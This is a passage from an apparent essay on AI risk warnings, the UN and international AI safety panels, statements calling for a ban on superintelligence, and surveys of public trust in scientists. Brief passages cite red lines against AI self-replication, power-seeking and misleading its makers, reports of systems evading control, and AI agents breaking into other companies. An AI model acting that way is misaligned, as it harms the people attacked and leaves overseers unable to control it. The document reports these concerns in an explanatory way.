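Bengio's team left the broader effects to other bodies, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the panel, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes the members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it may not consider military uses of AI.

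In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of the AI science panel by 117 votes to 2, with Russia and China in favour. According to the Associated Press article *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, the US voted against and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", although two of its members are American. Ukraine abstained because one member is Russian.

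Governments do not meet to approve the panel's text. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted some way for governments to guide the panel, and that richer countries fiercely opposed it. An Oxford proposal, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), offered a compromise in which an advisory council could amend the report by a two-thirds majority, but the General Assembly did not adopt it. The panel's members had to write their own rules instead.

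The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". The panel first met on 3 March and released the report on 1 July, whereas an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. The report shows some signs of haste, such as a disclaimer that describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". The disclaimer adds that members need not endorse every point.

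A week later Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the panel had smoothed over disagreement, although its mandate was to document disagreement as well as consensus. They noted that Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which was founded with technology wealth, had paid for the work, but that the report did not state the amounts or conditions. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest when they applied, but the panel had not published these disclosures. This matters because, by Oweke's count, four of the members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues do not claim that anyone has captured the panel, but they object that outsiders cannot check, which is a serious weakness in a body that relies on procedure.

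The two panels' similar warnings about control are also not fully independent. Bengio chairs one panel and co-chairs the other, two UN panellists were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and the UN report cites that report as a source. In Goldman's terms, the UN panel is partly a disciple of the other panel.

### Dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety resemble Pugwash more than either panel. The participants talk in private and then publish a joint statement. Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England, together with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao is a Turing Award winner, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu. Later meetings took place in Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September and Shanghai in July 2025. Hinton took part in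 the Shanghai meeting.

The Beijing statement was the most specific. The signers listed five "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, unduly increasing its own power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, and consistently misleading its makers about its ability to do any of these. Outsiders can watch for these acts, unlike a probability of extinction. But the line on cyberattacks applies to those that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", so OpenAI could argue that its agents' break-ins in 2026 fell short of it.

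In Venice the signers called AI safety a global public good and asked countries to prepare jointly for emergencies. In Shanghai they warned that some systems already showed signs of evading their makers' control and asked governments to require developers to prove their systems safe before deploying them.

Chinese officials have been more welcoming to the dialogues than American officials. Senior Chinese officials met participants in Beijing and again in Shanghai, and in the week of the Shanghai meeting Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. That same week the Trump administration published an AI plan that promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. An American sceptic could conclude that the dialogues help Beijing look responsible, much as critics of Pugwash said that it helped Moscow, but Chinese scientists were endorsing limits that would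 also bind Chinese laboratories, at a time when China is trying to catch up with the leading American companies. In September 2026, Axios reported, the two governments announced an official dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Nobody has shown that the scientists brought this about, and the break-ins that summer may have had more influence.

### A ban until the public agrees

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead.

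Hinton and Bengio signed the call for a prohibition, as did Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists the retired admiral Mike Mullen, formerly the most senior American military officer; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; the papal adviser Paolo Benanti; and Prince Harry. The number of signatures later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a separate petition.

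The pause letter claimed to speak for the public, but this statement would give the public a veto. Even if every computer scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban would remain until the public wanted it lifted. That answers Senator Kennedy's complaint about the biologists of 1975 and gives non-scientists a good reason to sign. Bannon has as much right as Hinton to an opinion on whether to take the risk, although his signature is no evidence about whether engineers can control a superintelligent system.

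The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met. Field's survey found AI experts in two camps, so a broad consensus might never form, and the required "strong public buy-in" could mean anything from an opinion poll to a referendum in every country. Critics including Dean Ball, a former technology adviser in the Trump White House, complained about the lack of detail on how a moratorium would work. According to the Center for AI Safety, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. The signers also disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although its first line calls for a prohibition.

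To show that public buy-in was missing, the institute released Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. On superhuman AI, 64 per cent said either that nobody should develop it or that developers should first confirm it was safe and controllable. Another 16 per cent were happy with development under current conditions. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5 per cent had supported unregulated development, but the poll results contradict his claim. Asked who should decide whether and how to build such systems, respondents ranked scientific organisations and government regulators highest, which suggests that many people would leave their half of the decision to experts.

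### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the institute brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that the guests did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry because they had found that companies ended up dominating such discussions.

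*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed on 4 March. Its 33 principles repeat the call to prohibit superintelligence and add many other demands, such as labels on AI-generated content, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for some executives. Nguyen writes that 94 per cent of those at the meeting approved even the least popular position. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Bannon and Rice signed again, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader.

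The list applies Sandman's advice on a large scale. Almost any American can find a familiar ally on it, which makes the Declaration hard to attack as partisan. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters and found that 89 per cent of Harris voters and 73 per cent of Trump voters preferred the Declaration's general approach. But one option combined human control, protection for children, privacy and accountability, while the other offered fast progress with few rules, so respondents could choose the first without giving up anything they wanted.

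The coalition's members will find it harder to agree on enforcement. The Declaration calls for independent oversight with "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override". Nader has spent his career asking for stronger regulators, while Bannon said in 2017 that he wanted the "deconstruction of the administrative state". Both could sign because the text names no agency. Some supporters had reservations from the start. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American trade union federation, endorsed the "spirit" of the principles and added its own demands on collective bargaining and copyright.

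Bengio signed both documents. He also chairs one of the two panels, co-chairs the other and helped to found the dialogues with China. In Pielke's terms, he is both an advocate of a ban and the leader of two bodies that are supposed to act as honest brokers. The other writers and reviewers limit what he could do with that position, but critics who distrust him can cite his overlapping roles to discredit all five efforts.

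### The Fields medallists

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI published its solution to the problem about fluid flow, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao was among them. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They argued that this harmed mathematics because the real goal is understanding, and a solution is only a proxy for it.

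The medallists did not need a procedure or a coalition to establish their standing, because they were describing their own field. Nobody could accuse them of speaking outside their expertise, and each of them could judge the harm without relying on the others. Even their value judgement was about the purpose of a discipline they know as well as anyone. Some of them may resent machines competing on the hard problems that made their reputations, but saying so does not answer their argument about understanding. A better reply is that other people pay for mathematics and use it, and an engineer who needs a correct answer may not care whether any mathematician understands the proof.

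## What surveys and experiments show about trust in scientists who speak out

People who warn about AI usually have to explain why anyone should trust them, which the Fields medallists did not have to do when they spoke about mathematics. How much they need to explain depends partly on how much the public already trusts scientists. Researchers have measured this trust often since the pandemic, in one case measuring trust in AI scientists separately. Others have run experiments in which participants rate the credibility of a fictional scientist who takes a position.

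### Trust in scientists as a whole

The largest recent survey found no general crisis of trust in scientists. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) questioned 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Respondents used 12 items to rate scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence (whether scientists mean well) and openness to other people's views. The average was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall.

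People were more confident in scientists' knowledge than in their motives. Average ratings were 4.02 for competence, 3.58 for integrity, 3.55 for benevolence and 3.33 for openness. Seventy-eight per cent thought scientists were qualified to do important research, 57 per cent thought most scientists were honest, and only 42 per cent thought scientists paid attention to what others believed. A scientist who warns the public needs the audience to believe in all four qualities, and those that matter most where trust is low were rated below competence.

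About 83 per cent of respondents said that scientists should communicate with the public about science, and only 23 per cent disagreed that scientists should advocate particular policies. But about a quarter chose the middle of the scale on questions like these, and the question about advocacy named no policy. People can easily approve of advocacy in general but dislike a particular case of it. Cologna and her colleagues suggest that future surveys check whether the answers change when the question names an issue.

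In most of the 68 countries surveyed, there was no clear link between people's politics and their trust in scientists. In several countries of Europe and North America, conservatives trusted scientists less, while in some countries of Eastern Europe, South-East Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted them more. The researchers suspect that what party leaders tell their supporters about scientists matters more than ideology itself.

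The United States is one of the countries where conservatives trust scientists less than liberals do, and the gap there is fairly new. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 adults from October 2025. In that survey, 77 per cent were at least fairly confident that scientists act for the good of the public, down from 87 per cent in April 2020. The figure was 90 per cent among Democrats, about the same as before the pandemic, and 65 per cent among Republicans. Republican confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has hardly changed since.

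The partisan gap in confidence was wider among college graduates than among people without a degree. Among Democrats, 56 per cent of graduates had a great deal of confidence in scientists, compared with 37 per cent of those without a degree. Among Republicans, the figures were 15 and 13 per cent.

Scientists' own conduct is probably only part of the reason trust in them has fallen. *The surprising truth about trust in science* draws on the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their confidence in the scientific community since 1973. More than 80 per cent have always had at least some confidence, but the share with a great deal of it dropped sharply in 2022. The paper cites research that treats the drop as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. If that is right, scientists can expect to regain only some of the lost trust by speaking more carefully.

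### Trust in AI scientists

All these surveys were about scientists in general. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* criticises research on trust for assuming that people see every scientific occupation alike. People see AI scientists differently from other scientists.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares public views of AI scientists with views of climate scientists and of scientists in general. Respondents from a panel that represents American adults rated 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover whether scientists are credible, unbiased and prudent, whether they correct their mistakes, and whether their work is beneficial. The researchers asked 1,538 people about climate scientists in November 2023. They asked 1,555 people about AI scientists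 and scientists in general in February 2024, and asked 1,716 people the same questions in February 2025.

| Average score from 1 to 5 (higher is more favourable) | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
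| Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all 13 items | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Respondents rated AI scientists 0.59 lower than scientists in general on trustworthiness, but only 0.26 lower on competence. They mostly accepted that AI scientists know their subject but doubted whether they are on the public's side. Experts who base a warning on their knowledge alone are therefore addressing a doubt that relatively few listeners have.

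The lowest score, for unintended consequences, is harder to interpret. People who believe AI research is causing unintended harm will give AI scientists a low mark for it, and that belief is close to what Hinton and Bengio have been telling the public. People who accept a warning may therefore think less of the profession that issued it. The question also covered AI scientists as a group, so respondents could not rate Bengio higher than a company engineer, and some may have been thinking of chief executives.

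AI scientists were much less divisive than climate scientists. The gap between liberals and conservatives in the last row of the table is for the whole scale, not just the statement about trustworthiness. For AI scientists, it shrank from 0.48 in 2024 to 0.28 in 2025. In 2025, ideology accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's views of AI scientists, compared with 17 per cent for scientists in general and 31 per cent for climate scientists in 2023. Ideology also predicted support for federal funding of climate research and of science in general, but not of AI research.

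An average can hide the difference between these two kinds of distrust. A country's average score is 3 if everyone gives scientists a 3, but also if half the people give them a 4 and the other half a 2. In the divided country, a scientist who issues a warning has supporters and opponents from the start, and policy may reverse whenever power changes hands, as American climate policy has. In the lukewarm country, where everyone gives a 3, the scientist has no loyal half to defend them, and almost everybody will find an accusation of bad faith plausible. But politicians of any party can take up the warning without seeming to change sides, which helps explain how Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders could both do so in September 2026.

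Distrust that crosses party lines is a better starting point for legislation than partisan distrust, but a worse one for getting people to defer to experts. The agreement between the parties may not last. In April 2020, 85 per cent of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, only a few points fewer than Democrats, but 20 months later the parties were more than 25 points apart. Walter and colleagues' latest survey round, from February 2025, also came well before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Either event could have changed how Americans view AI scientists, or which Americans distrust them.

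### What happens when a scientist takes a side

Scientists often worry that they will lose credibility if they recommend a policy. John Kotcher, who had seen this worry at first hand as a communications officer at the National Academy of Sciences, tested it with colleagues at George Mason University. They published the results in 2017 as *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*

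The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, by one of Kotcher's colleagues, reports that in the summer of 2014 participants read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes the versions as six levels of advocacy. There were 1,235 participants, so roughly 200 read each version.

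Wilson's credibility did not suffer when he discussed policy options, urged people to act, or called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, readers trusted him less only when he recommended building new nuclear power plants. Kotcher's team concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" for certain forms of advocacy. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), a release from the journal's publisher, the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

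Four members of the same team found a downside to speaking out in a second experiment, reported in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (Vraga, Myers and colleagues, 2018). In the autumn of 2015, they showed 808 Americans an extract from a newspaper article by a scientist, Dave Wilson, about the dangers of climate change, marijuana, flu or severe weather. Wilson offered no solutions. Earlier participants had rated climate change and marijuana as much more controversial than the other two subjects.

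Readers guessed Wilson's politics from his subject. On a five-point scale, they rated him almost half a point more conservative when he warned about marijuana than about flu, and a quarter of a point more liberal when he warned about climate change, though they still placed him near the middle. They also found him less credible than when he warned about flu, by 0.56 points on an eight-point scale for marijuana and 0.33 for climate change. These drops were separate from any effect of his perceived politics. But when the researchers looked at liberals and conservatives separately, seeming conservative helped Wilson with conservatives and hurt him more with liberals.

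These effects are modest, and some are uncertain. Climate change did not significantly reduce Wilson's credibility compared with severe weather. A programming error also gave the credibility scale eight buttons but only seven numbers, although every group saw the same scale.

The two experiments seem to disagree because they compared different things. In Kotcher's, every version of Wilson was a climate scientist posting about the climate, so readers who distrusted people who talk about climate change distrusted him in all six. The experiment measured only how much more trust he lost by going further. In Vraga's, the subject itself changed, and that lowered trust. A scientist who has already raised a divisive subject may therefore lose little more trust by recommending something, unless the recommendation is itself divisive. Recommending nuclear power may have been divisive because it was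 unpopular with many of the people most inclined to trust a climate scientist.

Endorsing a party damages trust more than endorsing a policy. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang tested the effect of *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president. In the summer of 2021, he randomly assigned more than 4,000 Americans to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement greatly reduced trust in *Nature* and also reduced trust in scientists in general. These readers also requested far fewer *Nature* articles on how well vaccines worked when Zhang offered them. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

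The journal's editors lost readers' trust on vaccines, a subject they knew about, and had no detectable influence on the election. The experiment covers one journal and one unusually polarising election, and most Trump supporters would never have heard of the endorsement if Zhang had not told them. His result is therefore a better guide to what happens when opponents publicise a scientist's politics than to the effects of an ordinary editorial.

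*Public perception of scientists* (Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum, 2023) tested the effect of a scientist's party label apart from any message. In March 2020, 1,005 American adults each looked at five pairs of imaginary scientists and chose the one they would prefer on a local advisory board. The scientists' sex, ethnicity, field and employer varied at random, and half the participants also saw each scientist's party. On average, people preferred independents to partisans. Democrats liked Democratic scientists and independents about equally, while Republicans favoured only Republicans. The scientist's field and employer mattered less to participants who saw the party.

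Scientists' employers affected how participants judged them, which is relevant to warnings from inside companies. Participants who saw no party labels were about nine percentage points more likely to choose a university scientist than a government one. They rated industry scientists lower on whether they cared about the public's interests. But Republicans were more inclined than Democrats to choose scientists from industry, while Democrats preferred those from universities. Independence from business may therefore matter more to Democrats than to Republicans. The percentages are less reliable than the general pattern because the sample leaned Democratic and few Americans have ever elected a scientist.

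The experiments suggest that scientists lose more trust the more directly they reveal an allegiance. The subject a scientist discusses is a weak clue to it, advocating a contested policy is a stronger one, and an endorsement makes it explicit. Timing may also explain part of the difference, because the George Mason experiments took place in 2014 and 2015, and Zhang's came after Republicans' confidence in scientists had fallen sharply.

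### Testing warnings about AI

None of those experiments concerned AI, and the ones that do mostly test the message rather than who delivers it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each round. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about human extinction came last.

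Extinction ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most groups, and its best result was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this is because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the test could not distinguish between them.

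The method measures only which messages people prefer to others, so extinction could come last and still move many people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could lower its average. A message about AI as a therapist did this to mental health, and another could have done it to extinction. The research came from campaigners who want the public to demand action on AI. They believe the risk of extinction is real, so they did not want that theme to fail, though the result supports the kind of campaign they recommend.

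Choosing the more compelling message is also different from believing a person. Eleven months after the test, Coxon's post about extinction reached a huge audience. This suggests that a theme that does badly as a slogan can attract attention when someone gives up a job to talk about it, though it does not show that the post persuaded anyone.

The survey that the physicist Greg Kestin ran with Nate Soares at Harvard in March 2026 came closer to testing a speaker's effect. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly with objections collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event.

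The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 did not change it.

People who knew little about AI existential risk changed their estimates of it most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that experts were better able to weigh the objections, which may be true, but two people are too few to show it.

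The results are weak evidence of Soares's authority. His audience had chosen to come, and 93 per cent of the 89 respondents agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement, and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The audience filled in the second survey straight after hearing about the danger for an hour, and some may have felt pressure to agree. There was no comparison group, and Soares co-authored the study.

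In a randomised trial that did vary the messenger, the choice of messenger made almost no difference. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short text about AI's effect on the environment. The text was favourable or unfavourable, and came from a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The unfavourable text lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The favourable text raised it by 20 or 21 points, depending on the messenger. Of the many other outcomes, the messenger affected only how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it.

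This trial does not show that the speaker never matters. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both groups heard the same science, either directly from a scientist or secondhand. Neither messenger had a party affiliation, an employer with a stake in the answer, or a history that readers might dislike. Electricity use is also something people can imagine measuring. A trial closer to the real dispute would attribute the same forecast of extinction to a chief executive, a former employee who had given up shares, and a university professor.

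### Agreeing with a warning and trusting its source

Polls show most Americans now share the general worry about AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 80 per cent of 1,397 adults were very or somewhat concerned about it. Fifty-five per cent expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 per cent a year earlier.

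By the autumn, pollsters were asking more directly about the subject of the warnings. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, Our World in Data's November 2026 comparison of surveys. In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* found that 64 per cent held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 per cent thought development was too slow.

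Worry about AI is less partisan than most American arguments about science, though not perfectly even. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and found that 49 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans considered AI highly risky for society. Age made more difference, with 57 per cent of people aged 18 to 25 saying so and 44 per cent of those 65 or over. But in the Quinnipiac poll five months later, 49 per cent of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 28 per cent of Republicans. The two surveys asked different questions, so the wider gap may not mean that opinion changed. If it did, the change began before the warnings of that summer.

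The public may still distrust the people who issue the warnings. Eom and colleagues found that the parties had similar views on the risks of AI but differed on whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. Trust in AI companies is lower still. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. The question covers all businesses that use AI, not only those that build it. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30 to 20 per cent, and 41 per cent had no trust at all. Republicans were the most trusting group, at 35 per cent, but that was down six points in a year. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a 2025 survey of five countries in which 42 per cent of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind when they built their models,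 while 33 per cent thought they did.

These answers are consistent. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless has a reason to expect harm from AI, and will agree with the extinction statement without giving any weight to Sam Altman's signature on it. Others may agree with it because they worry about their jobs. In the March poll, 70 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56 per cent a year before. Campaigners who quote a poll count both groups as supporters, though neither has deferred to an expert.

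How strongly people hold the view also matters. In the five-country survey, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, although around 60 per cent of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of it. People can agree with a poll statement without giving anything up. Their trust in an AI scientist matters much more when the scientist tells them they need to accept slower progress, higher prices or a lost contract.
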